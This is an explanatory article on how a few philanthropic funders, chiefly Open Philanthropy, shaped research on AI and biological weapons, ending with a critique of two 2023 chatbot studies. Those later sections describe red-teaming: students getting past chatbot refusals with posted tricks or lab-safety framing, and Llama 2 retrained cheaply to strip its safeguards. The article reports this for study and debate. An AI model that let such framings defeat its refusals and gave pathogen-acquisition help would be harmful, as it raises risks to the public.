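# How concentrated philanthropic funding shaped research on AI and biological weapons

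## Who pays for research on AI and biological weapons

Research on AI and biological weapons examines whether artificial intelligence makes it easier to deliberately start a deadly outbreak, and what could prevent such an outbreak. Governments and AI companies pay for some of this work. Much of the rest depends on a few philanthropic funders, above all Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. These funders already had beliefs about which biological dangers matter most. Critics suspect that those beliefs determined what researchers studied, what went unfunded, and in some cases what researchers were willing to claim. Defenders answer that the funders paid early for work others neglected, and that governments and companies later took up the same questions for their own reasons.

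### Terms

A threat model is a specific account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what now stops them. Whoever chooses the threat model for a study also decides much of the study's design. In one common threat model, a novice with little or no biology training turns to a chatbot for help, and lack of skill is the main barrier. In another, a state programme, which is a government's effort to develop or keep biological weapons, already has trained staff at work. Evidence about one applies poorly to the other, so an analyst worried about a government with its own virologists learns very little from a trial with novices.

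Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they already have, usually the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift by comparison with the internet. A chatbot can answer a biology question perfectly and still give no uplift if the same person would have found the answer with a search engine.

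The research covers two kinds of AI system. Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from text. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design proteins or genetic sequences. Worries about novices have mostly concerned language models, because design tools take some training to use.

A global catastrophic biological risk is the risk of a biological event severe enough to damage human civilisation as a whole. Such an event would be far worse than a serious outbreak, and most public health work never has to consider one. The idea is important in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Several of the funders discussed here came out of that movement. The reasoning is roughly that an event which could end civilisation would be so bad that making it even slightly less likely is worth a large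 sum. Someone who accepts this will rank biological dangers quite differently from a health ministry that counts expected deaths over the next decade.

### The main payers

Coefficient Giving started its biosecurity programme five years before COVID-19. The programme's web page, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. Its staff regard COVID-19 as far from the worst case and think that biotechnology and AI could produce events that derail centuries of progress or even cause human extinction. Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

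Some of Coefficient Giving's spending on AI and biology comes from its AI safety programme rather than that fund. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, cites the organisation's support for LAB-Bench, a set of biology test questions that developers use to check new models before release. The article describes Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropy for AI safety and expresses hope that other donors will correct the two funders' blind spots. It adds that many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees want no single source to supply more than a minority of their budget. The article is frank about the funders' dominance, but that frankness also supports its appeal for more donors.

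Sentinel Bio is a younger and more specialised fund. In the near term, it focuses on preventing risks where emerging technology meets biology, according to *Claire Qureshi, MBA*, the Hertz Foundation's profile of the fund's chief executive.

AI companies pay partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Its *Latest from the FMF* reports that the Forum supported two sets of test questions about dangerous biology through a grant programme, the AI Safety Fund, and that it and Sentinel Bio were paying for a large laboratory study of novices. Governments also pay, most visibly through the United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the total at up to £300 million, but up to £200 million of that is credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity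 lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

These funders often support the same grantees, so the list of funders can look varied even when few people receive the money. Coefficient Giving has supported SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models and looks for new pathogens in wastewater, for its detection work. The Frontier Model Forum's grant programme paid for SecureBio's virology test, and in 2026 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to speed up detection.

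### Four per cent or eighty

How concentrated the funding is depends on which total it is measured against. In early 2024, a contractor for Open Philanthropy posted an estimate on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, that foundations spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, defined loosely to include vaccines, influenza and antibiotic resistance. He started from more than 100 foundations, went through annual reports and grant databases, and set a low and a high figure for each funder.

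Health foundations dominate that total. He put the Wellcome Trust at $374 million, the Gates Foundation at $328 million, the vaccine coalition CEPI at $177 million and the Novo Nordisk Foundation at $109 million. Open Philanthropy came seventh, at $30 million. Three smaller funders of similar outlook (Effective Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Founders Pledge) brought the effective-altruist sum to a little over $40 million:

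$40 million ÷ $1,000 million = 4%

A reader then asked how dominant effective-altruist funders were in work aimed specifically at global catastrophic biological risk. Probably more than 80% of the philanthropic money, the contractor replied, though he was not hugely confident. The numerator has not moved. For $40 million to make up 80%, the whole pot must be about $50 million:

$40 million ÷ $50 million = 80%

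On those numbers Open Philanthropy alone supplied some 60% of the pot, and every foundation outside effective altruism supplied $10 million between them.

The $10 million figure is the weak point because the contractor never added it up. He inferred that it was small because he had looked for other philanthropic money with this purpose and found hardly any, and because the policy institutes he did find, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also received grants from Open Philanthropy. His method also partly determined the result. He assigned all the effective-altruist money to catastrophic risk and nearly all the health foundations' money to other categories, so a vaccine grant from Wellcome did not count even if the vaccine platform would help in an engineered pandemic.

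One commenter objected on this ground. If a tenth of the $309 million that the contractor classified as rapid-vaccine funding also reduces catastrophic risk, the total rises from $50 million to about $81 million, and the effective-altruist share falls to just under half. But a vaccine grant doesn't fund research on what a chatbot can help a novice do, so it seems right to exclude vaccine funding from the narrower question of who sets the research agenda on AI and biology.

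The contractor spent no more than 40 hours on his $1 billion estimate and was about 70% confident that the true total lay between $500 million and $2 billion. He thought his figures could be off by a factor of about five because people disagree about what "biosecurity" means. Readers found that he had made a mistake in splitting spending between topics and had read a five-year US federal budget request of $88 billion as an annual figure. The corrected federal figure was $24.3 billion for 2023, about 600 times what effective-altruist funders gave. The 80% is a share of philanthropic funding only, and he guessed that governments, mainly the US government, pay for most of the work on catastrophic biological risk.

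Open Philanthropy paid for the estimate, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now directs its biosecurity team, gave feedback on it. Their involvement is a reason for some caution, but less than it might seem, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and the contractor posted his spreadsheet for anyone to check. The published grants make the numerator the most reliable number in the estimate.

He had only an impression of who funded work on AI and biology specifically. He struggled to find work explicitly on the subject that an effective-altruist funder, usually Open Philanthropy, had not paid for. His examples were the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He guessed that annual spending was between $1 million and $10 million, possibly a fair bit less. His own list includes an exception, the Musk Foundation, with $1.3 million under AI and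 biology. He had not looked at AI safety budgets, which fund much of the research on the misuse of AI. Open Philanthropy also provided a large part of AI safety funding, so including those budgets might well have raised its share.

That impression is now out of date, at least in its strong form. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* reports a September 2026 grant from a large general-purpose foundation to study whether models' test scores predict what people can do with the models. This $3.4 million grant alone would have fallen well inside the contractor's range for the entire field two years earlier.

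### What Coefficient Giving asked for in 2026

Coefficient Giving's spending has grown much faster than the 2024 figures suggest. Its *Request for Proposals*, an open call for biosecurity projects that closed in May 2026, puts the team's expected grants for the year at more than $100 million. That is over three times the contractor's figure for the same funder and more than a third of the all-time total on the fund's web page. Coefficient Giving said in the announcement that the problems looked increasingly urgent and that its team wanted to "spend more and spend faster".

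The request sets out four priority categories:

- Transmission suppression: masks, air filters, disinfectant vapours and other means of keeping people from breathing in pathogens.
- Technical safeguards and governance: reducing the chance that terrorists, states or AI agents acquire powerful biological weapons. This covers tests of AI models, with a stated interest in "rule-in" evaluations, and synthesis screening, which means checking orders for made-to-order DNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger.
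- Policy and advocacy: informing officials and the public, and supporting new rules.
- Field-building: fellowships, training, events and media, to bring people into the work.

Only the safeguards category is mainly about AI. A good part of the $100 million will go to work on masks and air, but the request gives no budget for each category, so readers can't tell from it how much will go to research on AI and biology.

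Coefficient Giving warns applicants that it is much less likely to fund six kinds of work outside its core priorities: intelligence-gathering against bad actors, detection of unknown pathogens by genetic sequencing, rapid diagnostics, germicidal ultraviolet light, protection of the food supply against attacks on agriculture, and drugs or vaccines that would work against many pathogens. Antibiotic resistance, on which foundations spent an estimated $114 million a year in the 2024 count, appears on neither list.

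Somewhat oddly, the second list includes sequencing-based detection and ultraviolet light, which the fund's own web page presents as examples of what its grantees do. As of April 2026, the request set a higher bar for both, and for detection the funder preferred to pay for advocacy so that governments would bear the cost. SecureBio's $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation was for this kind of detection, which shows that a topic can lose priority with one funder and still get money if another wealthy funder shares the concern.

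More such funders may emerge. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock-market listings. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Berger's projection covers all causes, and little of the money may go to biology. Most of it would also come from people who made their money in AI, so more donors might not bring a wider range of outlooks.

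### Selection and inducement

Funders can shape a field through selection or inducement, and people who argue about these funders often fail to distinguish the two. In selection, a funder supports people who already hold a view. In inducement, the money leads people to change their topic or their claims. As an example of selection, a biologist alarmed about engineered pandemics might get a grant, hire staff and publish ten papers, while another who thinks the danger is remote goes back to studying malaria. Neither has changed their views, but a newcomer who reads the literature will find mostly alarm.

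Selection involves no dishonesty, and every funder with a purpose does it. It may still distort the published record more than inducement does, because no individual paper will show a fault. It is also hard to measure, because nobody keeps a list of the proposals that sceptical researchers never wrote.

Coefficient Giving openly encourages researchers to work on topics it chooses. Its 2026 request for proposals lists hypothetical projects the team would like to see, and promising applicants may get feedback and help to "refine or adjust their proposals". A separate programme pays people to move into biosecurity careers. None of this is improper, since a request for proposals is meant to influence what people propose. The serious charge is that a researcher who would otherwise have written "the evidence is weak" made a stronger claim with the next grant in mind. That may happen without a conscious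 decision, which makes the charge hard to prove or deny.

Grantees know of the problem, and some have adopted safeguards. SecureBio was testing OpenAI's models when it accepted money from the OpenAI Foundation, an obvious conflict of interest. Under the terms SecureBio published, the grant can pay only for detection, the team that tests models has separate leadership and budgets, and the funder may not restrict what anyone at SecureBio researches, publishes or says. These terms guard against direct pressure but do less about indirect pressure, since an organisation with $17.2 million from one funder has reason to want a second grant from it.

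Four questions help to tell these possibilities apart, and the same four apply to every case, from the first chatbot studies to DNA screening:

1. Did the idea come before the money?
2. Did payers with other outlooks choose the same question?
3. Did researchers publish results that were unwelcome to the funder?
4. Did claims change after a grant, without new evidence to explain the change?

If a researcher warned of a danger in print before receiving any grant, the funder selected that view and did not create it. But Open Philanthropy has made biosecurity grants since about 2015, so even if a researcher published an idea in 2020, before a particular grant, Open Philanthropy may already have supported that person's earlier work.

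Support from different kinds of funders is good evidence that a research question has merit beyond one funder's philosophy. A health foundation, a defence ministry and an AI company have little reason to share effective altruism's view of the far future, but they may not have reached the question independently. Coefficient Giving pays for work to educate policymakers, and a minister's decision to fund the same research is weaker evidence if the minister has heard from its grantees for three years than if the minister has never met them.

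Which results are unwelcome depends on the funder. A fund that exists to reduce biological risk might be disappointed to learn that chatbots add nothing to that risk, while an AI company would have more to fear from learning that they add a lot. Joint funding by the two is therefore a partial safeguard, because either result would disappoint one of them. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, for example, jointly paid for a laboratory trial. Before it began, the Forum promised that an independent advisory board would review the results before publication. The resulting paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), discloses that each funder had one representative on that board, which authorised publication. The funders also advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. Two seats on an expert board fall well short of a veto, and the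 results were published, but calling the board independent was an overstatement.

It is harder for outsiders to know why results go unpublished in this field than in most sciences. Some findings are information hazards, true information that could help someone cause harm if published, and researchers have good reason to withhold them. Outsiders can't distinguish these from results withheld because they embarrassed a funder.

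When a researcher's claims change after a grant, the grant is only one of many possible explanations. AI models improve within months, so a researcher who was calm one year and alarmed the next can nearly always point to a new model as the reason. It helps to compare the claim with what models could do at the time, and the grantee with researchers who had no grant and were looking at the same models. If both groups changed their views in the same way, the grant probably explains little of the change.

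## The move toward global catastrophic risk before chatbots, 2014–2021

Open Philanthropy was looking into engineered pandemics nearly a decade before researchers began testing whether chatbots could help someone cause one. Its staff, who then worked within the charity evaluator GiveWell, began with what they called a "shallow investigation", a quick look to decide whether a field deserves a longer one. The resulting *Biosecurity* rested mainly on conversations with four people in 2013. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, took part in at least one of these conversations, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013).

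The staff chose biosecurity because biological threats might pose a global catastrophic risk, which could make prevention very valuable. They didn't yet know whether the risk was that large and left the question for further research. They guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat, and thought a terrorist attack might do less harm than a major influenza pandemic. For the future, they worried more about engineered pathogens, partly because they expected dangerous work to require less and less training. Much the same worry motivated the later studies of novices and chatbots.

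Biosecurity also attracted Open Philanthropy because it was neglected. The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, but less than a tenth went to programmes devoted solely to it. Open Philanthropy found that the Sloan, Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had all left the field. Among foundations, only the Skoll Global Threats Fund still had a dedicated programme, and it had spent about $1.5 million in 2011. A new donor could not match the government's spending, so Open Philanthropy's staff suspected that advocacy would bring the highest returns.

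Open Philanthropy therefore chose catastrophic risk as its criterion before it knew much about the field, and did not take that criterion from the experts it consulted. This was not improper, since a funder looking for catastrophic risks has to start with a list of candidates.

### The Johns Hopkins grants

One of the four people consulted was Tom Inglesby, who directed a think tank at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that later became the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In October 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the think tank $2.7 million for an existing training programme (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it another $16 million over three years, the funder's largest biosecurity grant up to then.

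In Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), staff justified the grant by a "two-part gap": little recent work dealt explicitly with global catastrophic risks, and biosecurity had little independent policy research of any kind. They estimated that the Center's annual budget would rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million. One funder would then supply most of it:

$16 million ÷ 3 years = $5.3 million a year

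$5.3 million ÷ $8 million = 67%

By the funder's rough breakdown, only about half of the new money paid for growth, meaning new hires and project costs. Of the rest, $1.3 million a year replaced support from the Center's former host, and $1.5 million a year paid for staff to move off projects they considered less important.

Open Philanthropy knew that the Center gave catastrophic risks lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, and listed this among the risks to the grant's success. Its staff weren't much concerned, because they planned to work with the Center on choosing projects. The Center planned to spend about a third of its total funding and staff time on catastrophic risks. This looks like a mild form of inducement, in which a funder shifts a grantee's topics on public terms.

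There is less reason to suspect that the money changed what the Center's researchers were willing to claim. The grant was mostly unrestricted. Inglesby's interest in pathogens with pandemic potential predated these grants, since he had co-written a paper on them in 2015. Open Philanthropy also singled out for praise a 2015 survey in which experts disagreed considerably about how likely a bioterrorist attack was, which suggests that it did not want only alarming findings.

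The renewal came in September 2019. Good Ventures' *CHS* (2019) lists $19.5 million over three years, while Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) lists $20.2 million after a 2022 update.

Other grantees received much less. Georgetown University's Center for Global Health Science and Security got $3.5 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, got $1.9 million for work on catastrophic biological risks. NTI announced the grant in a statement that also said it was hiring Jaime Yassif, who had been the Open Philanthropy programme officer behind the $16 million Hopkins grant. Such moves are common in small fields, but they make it harder to tell a grantee's priorities from a funder's.

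### Lentzos's objection

In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, published an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* titled *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* It was an early public criticism of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work by an established researcher, and later complaints about AI and biology repeat much of it.

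Lentzos noted that biosecurity covers natural disease, laboratory accidents, reckless research, and deliberate attacks by states or others, and that these dangers are not equally likely. Global catastrophes are among the least likely, yet Open Philanthropy was directing its money toward them.

There are few experienced biosecurity researchers, and she argued that the new money was absorbing much of their capacity and focusing their attention on one narrow and "extremely unlikely" part of the subject. If she was right, other parts of the field would suffer even if nobody cut their budgets.

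She also argued that Open Philanthropy's large grants to a few chosen organisations gave their views extra weight. In her view, the funder was gaining influence over international policy without answering to any government, and faster than scholars could examine the effects. She warned that heavy investment in one kind of risk "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking, scope of inquiry, and policy responses".

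The Hopkins grants support her point about concentrated funding. Her word "irreversibly" is harder to defend, because Sloan, Carnegie and MacArthur had all entered and left the field within living memory. She gave few concrete examples of harm, but her essay was mostly a case for scrutiny, and that case was reasonable.

Her central premise, that catastrophes are unlikely, is where she and the funder really part. Open Philanthropy could accept it and still disagree about priorities, because it multiplies the chance of an event by the size of the loss. Take two dangers, with invented numbers. One kills 100,000 people every year. The other has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone alive:

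8 billion × 1/10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths a year

By that calculation, the unlikely danger is eight times worse than the everyday one, even without counting the future generations who would never be born. But if the chance is one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, and the everyday danger is more than twelve times worse unless those future generations count for a lot. So calling a danger "extremely unlikely" doesn't settle which is worse without an estimate of how unlikely it is, and Open Philanthropy's staff had found no systematic estimates when they looked.

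### The replies, and what researchers said in private

Effective altruists discussed the essay online soon after it appeared. The fullest defence of Open Philanthropy came from an adviser to philanthropists, who admitted to being biased by the job. The adviser thought Lentzos treated funding as a fixed pot, when it would have been natural to ask Open Philanthropy to fund other biosecurity work as well. The adviser also argued that governments steer research too, and that because they face elections every few years, they tend to neglect distant dangers and people in other countries. Finally, the adviser saw a contradiction in describing researchers as highly intelligent yet easily swayed by a rich donor, and suggested that Open Philanthropy's arguments, rather than its money, might have persuaded them.

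The Hopkins figures give the first of these replies some support. If the Center spent a third of an $8 million budget on catastrophic risks, it would have about $5.3 million left for everything else, as much as its entire budget before the grant. Its other work therefore didn't have to shrink for lack of money. But senior people's time doesn't grow with a budget, and the grant took some of that time away from other projects. Both sides can be right, since the funder could add money to the field while drawing on the same few experts.

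The Center had relied heavily on federal grants and contracts, which Open Philanthropy thought had limited its independence. Open Philanthropy's funding was meant to let the Center make more candid recommendations, but it also made the Center dependent on Open Philanthropy for two-thirds of its income.

Persuasion is much harder to assess, because the funder's arguments and money reached the field together. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Claire Zabel, a programme officer at the funder, told an audience of effective altruists that many people in biosecurity had become interested in catastrophic risks. Her example was a special issue of the journal *Health Security*, to which many people had submitted articles. That is decent evidence of interest, though the journal belonged to the funder's largest biosecurity grantee. A better test would be whether researchers with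 no grant or prospect of one changed their minds at the same rate.

The person who started the online discussion of Lentzos's essay had talked to biosecurity researchers and become convinced that a single funder could strongly influence a field's direction. By this person's account, the researchers were excited to have a major new funder but wary of the sudden change in which research could easily get money. The same person said that some established people in the field had turned to catastrophic risks because of the grants, and that the researchers considered these risks a valid concern but not important enough to crowd out everything else.

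This is weak evidence. The writer named nobody, did not say how many people had talked, and withheld details so that researchers would keep speaking freely. The writer also conceded that the account might reflect personal interpretation as much as the researchers' opinions. Anonymity could bias the testimony in either direction, because people with a grievance may talk more and people hoping for a grant may soften what they say. Another participant suggested surveying leading researchers about how the money had changed their field, which would have been far more useful.

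Still, the account fits what the funder's staff said in public. Zabel acknowledged that many people were sceptical and feared that speculative dangers would divert money from people suffering now. She called that worry "very reasonable", and she had no obvious motive to exaggerate it.

### The lone attacker before Open Philanthropy

In 2019, Lentzos objected to using catastrophe as a yardstick. The later complaint that chatbot research concentrates on novices and lone attackers is a separate one, because an interest in catastrophe did not by itself lead to a focus on amateurs. Part of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's early grant money was for reducing biological threats from "powerful actors" and strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons. Zabel also named risks from states as a possible niche for effective altruists.

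Fear of terrorists and lone attackers also predates this money. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to mount biological attacks in the early 1990s, before killing 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* recalls Richard Preston's late-1990s novel *The Cobra Event*, about an attacker with an engineered virus. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The G8 governments responded to that year's attacks with a ten-year, $20 billion partnership to keep weapons of mass destruction of every kind away from terrorists. *Make science evolve into a One Health approach to improve health* describes the partnership's history.

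None of the real attackers was a novice. Aum had trained scientists, and the FBI eventually blamed the anthrax letters on a researcher at a US Army laboratory. People began discussing untrained attackers mainly because of synthetic biology, the effort to make living things easier to engineer. Mukunda, Oye and Mohr, in *What rough beast?*, expected the new methods to open biology to "a larger pool of people". Governments noticed as well, and Lentzos (2016) cites a background document for the 2011 review of the Biological Weapons Convention that listed amateur communities and educational kits among the trends widening access to laboratory work.

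Philanthropy also funded work in this earlier phase, through the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a general-purpose American foundation. Sloan began a biosecurity programme in 2000, before the anthrax letters, and spent $44.1 million on it over ten years. It paid for the US National Academies' Fink report, on the misuse of biological research, and for an Interpol programme to train police to counter bioterrorism. Paula Olsiewski, who ran the Sloan programme, told GiveWell in 2013 that it had also supported work to stop people from ordering the DNA of harmful viruses by post, and that Sloan had helped to get the FBI involved with do-it-yourself biology.

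The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent nearly $10 million more on a synthetic biology programme between 2005 and 2014, according to its *Synthetic Biology*. One early grant supported *Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007), which set out options for governing the technology.

The idea that amateurs could make biological weapons had enough support to attract critics before Open Philanthropy had much of a biosecurity programme. An article by Catherine Jefferson, Lentzos and Claire Marris in the collection *Dual-use life science research and biosecurity in the 21st century* (2015) challenges the "myths" of synthetic biology as a security threat. Lentzos is less worried about lone actors than about states, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Filippa Lentzos on Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. In 2017 she also criticised Bill Gates for drawing attention to bioterrorists.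 Gates had told the Munich Security Conference that a fast-moving pathogen, natural or spread by a terrorist, might kill more than 30 million people in a year.

The threat model predates Open Philanthropy's funding, and funders with quite different outlooks had already taken it seriously. But it may not have spread on its merits alone, because Sloan's grants helped sustain it through the 2000s.

Some of the practices Lentzos disliked were already established by then. Sloan had invited proposals from a few chosen people and organisations, and the largest beneficiaries included the think tank that later moved to Johns Hopkins. Olsiewski (2009) wrote that one aim of Sloan's synthetic biology work was to "create a cadre of young scholars".

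### What the new funder added

Open Philanthropy worked on a larger scale, giving the Hopkins center $38.9 million in three grants between 2016 and 2019. That was nearly as much as Sloan had spent on its entire biosecurity programme in a decade, though the gap would be wider after adjusting for inflation. Hardly any other foundation was funding such work by then, so the money mattered more than the same sum would have in 2005.

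Philanthropists funded biosecurity before they began ranking dangers by whether they could end civilisation. Sloan had concentrated on national security and on preparing cities, companies and households for an attack. In 2017, researchers at the Hopkins center interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries and found that few people in biosecurity ranked dangers this way. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) reported that the experts had no shared definition of a global catastrophic biological risk. Most thought first of familiar natural pandemics, such as the 1918 influenza. Some thought the term could be polarising, because it usually leaves out the everyday infectious diseases of poorer countries.

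Those findings were probably unwelcome to anyone promoting the concept, but the Center published them, framed as advice on how to win people over. Schoch-Spana and colleagues wanted to advance the "science and social legitimacy" of the issue, and recommended that advocates use the word "pandemic" in place of the less appealing term. The Center was now teaching others to campaign on catastrophic risks, though two years earlier Open Philanthropy had described it as less interested in them than Open Philanthropy was. The Center's researchers also took the idea to effective altruists. In *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Watson (2018) presented the Center's proposed definition at one of the movement's conferences.

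*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, compared the value of spending to reduce the risk of small incidents, disasters and human extinction. Snyder-Beattie was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. By September 2019 he was at Open Philanthropy, where he investigated the second large Hopkins grant. He clearly held his views on extinction risk before the funder hired him.

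Open Philanthropy also trained newcomers, and it deliberately selected them for their outlook. Zabel said the early-career programme was for people "relatively value aligned with our view on biosecurity", with a particular interest in catastrophic risks. She mentioned six successful applicants, one of whom was still deciding, and five people eventually shared about $570,000 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2018). The next round, in 2019 and 2020, totalled $1.4 million, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.1 million in 2021.

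For the 2022 round, Open Philanthropy explicitly sought applicants whose chief interest was catastrophic biological risk and its effect on "the very long-run future", and asked for a personal statement covering their broader views on such risks. It gave the Hopkins doctoral track in health security as an example of a suitable course. Students already enrolled elsewhere could apply for money to make their studies more relevant to catastrophic risks, so the scheme could change people's topics as well as reward their existing beliefs.

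The sums were small compared with the Hopkins grants, and Zabel worried about pushing people toward a career path that the funder did not yet understand well. Still, a few dozen graduate students can make a real difference in a field with so few specialists. These students were selected partly because they agreed with Open Philanthropy about which dangers matter most, so any later agreement from them is little evidence that the funder was right.

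## The 2023 chatbot studies and the charge that funding shaped them

Two small studies from 2023 helped turn the old fear of amateur attackers into a fear about chatbots. Both came from a group of researchers around Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and several of them also worked at SecureBio. Policy papers soon cited the first study as evidence that AI makes biological attacks easier. In November 2023 a pseudonymous critic argued that neither study showed this, and that Open Philanthropy had funded much of the literature that cited the studies.

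### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four people. Each group had one computer and one hour to try to get GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and other chatbots to explain how someone might cause a pandemic. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. The paper is based on what each group reported at the end.

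The chatbots named four viruses that experts regard as pandemic threats and explained in outline how a person might obtain them. They occasionally refused to answer, but two groups got past the refusals with tricks already posted online. The third group phrased its questions as worries about laboratory accidents and met no refusals. Nobody attempted laboratory work.

Soice and colleagues called their study a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that it lacked detailed records and repeated prompts. They noted that the students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. Yet they concluded in their abstract that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly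 identified".

No group tried the same task with search engines alone. This hardly affects the finding that the chatbots' safeguards were weak in mid-2023, since the exercise showed them failing. But it does affect the conclusion about access, which is a claim about uplift. A fourth group with only a search engine might have found just as much in an hour, or very little, and the exercise can't show which. The students could also search the web, so it's hard to know how much of what they learned came from the chatbots.

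### The altered Llama

The second study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, October 2023), dealt with open models. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately and retrain it, for instance to stop it refusing requests. The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, who had to find out how to obtain the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because they thought it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today, since most people have some immunity to its descendants.

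Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One was the version Meta had released, and the other had been retrained to drop its safeguards and then trained further on virology papers. The researchers told participants to pose as bioterrorists and say so openly, which 11 of the 17 did consistently. They wanted the released model to refuse, as a well-protected future model would, so that comparing the two versions would show how much protection is lost when someone removes the safeguards.

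The original model almost always refused openly malicious requests, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more useful. None gathered enough information to obtain the virus in the one to three hours they had, though one came very close. False answers from the model wasted a lot of their time.

The researchers had privately drawn up a checklist of the information needed, using public sources. When participants missed an item, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves and found that it could supply the information if asked the right question. According to their own tests, a user able to recognise false answers could get through the easiest route in about 30 minutes. That figure applies to someone who already knows what to ask and which answers to discard, so it measures what the model contained and is little guide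 to what a novice would get out of it.

This study did compare a model with safeguards to the same model without them, which supports a conclusion about safeguards. The first retraining to remove them cost about $200, while training such a model from scratch would cost an estimated $3–6 million in rented computing. But Gopal and colleagues also concluded that releasing the weights of advanced models will spread enough knowledge to acquire pandemic agents. To support that, they needed to show that people could not have learned the same things without the model, and this study had no search-only group either.

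A search-only group would have improved the study but probably not fixed it. Splitting 17 people in two leaves eight or nine in each group, and their knowledge of biology varied widely. Nobody completed the task, so any difference would have had to appear in partial scores, and only a very large one would have been convincing.

### Substitution and blockers

The critic, who writes as 1a3orn, published *Propaganda or Science* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. 1a3orn proposes two conditions that any case for restricting open models on biological grounds should meet. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model provides, or will provide, information that people can't easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that lack of such information is a significant part of what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn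 draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is probably access to refined uranium and censoring physics textbooks would be pointless.

The first principle is hard to dispute as a demand for evidence, because it is close to the definition of uplift. A reader of the essay rightly objected that small inconveniences deter people, so a chatbot could raise the danger even if every fact it gives is already online. But that makes a search-only group more necessary, because comparing chatbot users with that group would show how much the inconvenience matters.

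The second principle is trickier than it looks. 1a3orn imagines that knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty and something else the other 99.9%, so that a chatbot could remove only the 0.1%. But an attacker has to get past every obstacle, and the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one would-be attacker in ten gets past the stage of learning what to do, and one in a thousand of those succeeds in the laboratory:

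1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000

If a chatbot gets everyone through the first stage, the chance of success rises tenfold to 1 in 1,000, although the laboratory is still by far the bigger obstacle. This holds only if the people the chatbot helps are as good in the laboratory as those who would have passed the first stage without it. One commenter with a molecular biology degree doubted that, finding it hard to imagine someone who could accurately follow a chatbot's increasingly complex instructions but couldn't have found the information elsewhere. If so, the increase would be far smaller than tenfold. Neither of the 2023 studies provides evidence on this, because neither had participants do laboratory work.

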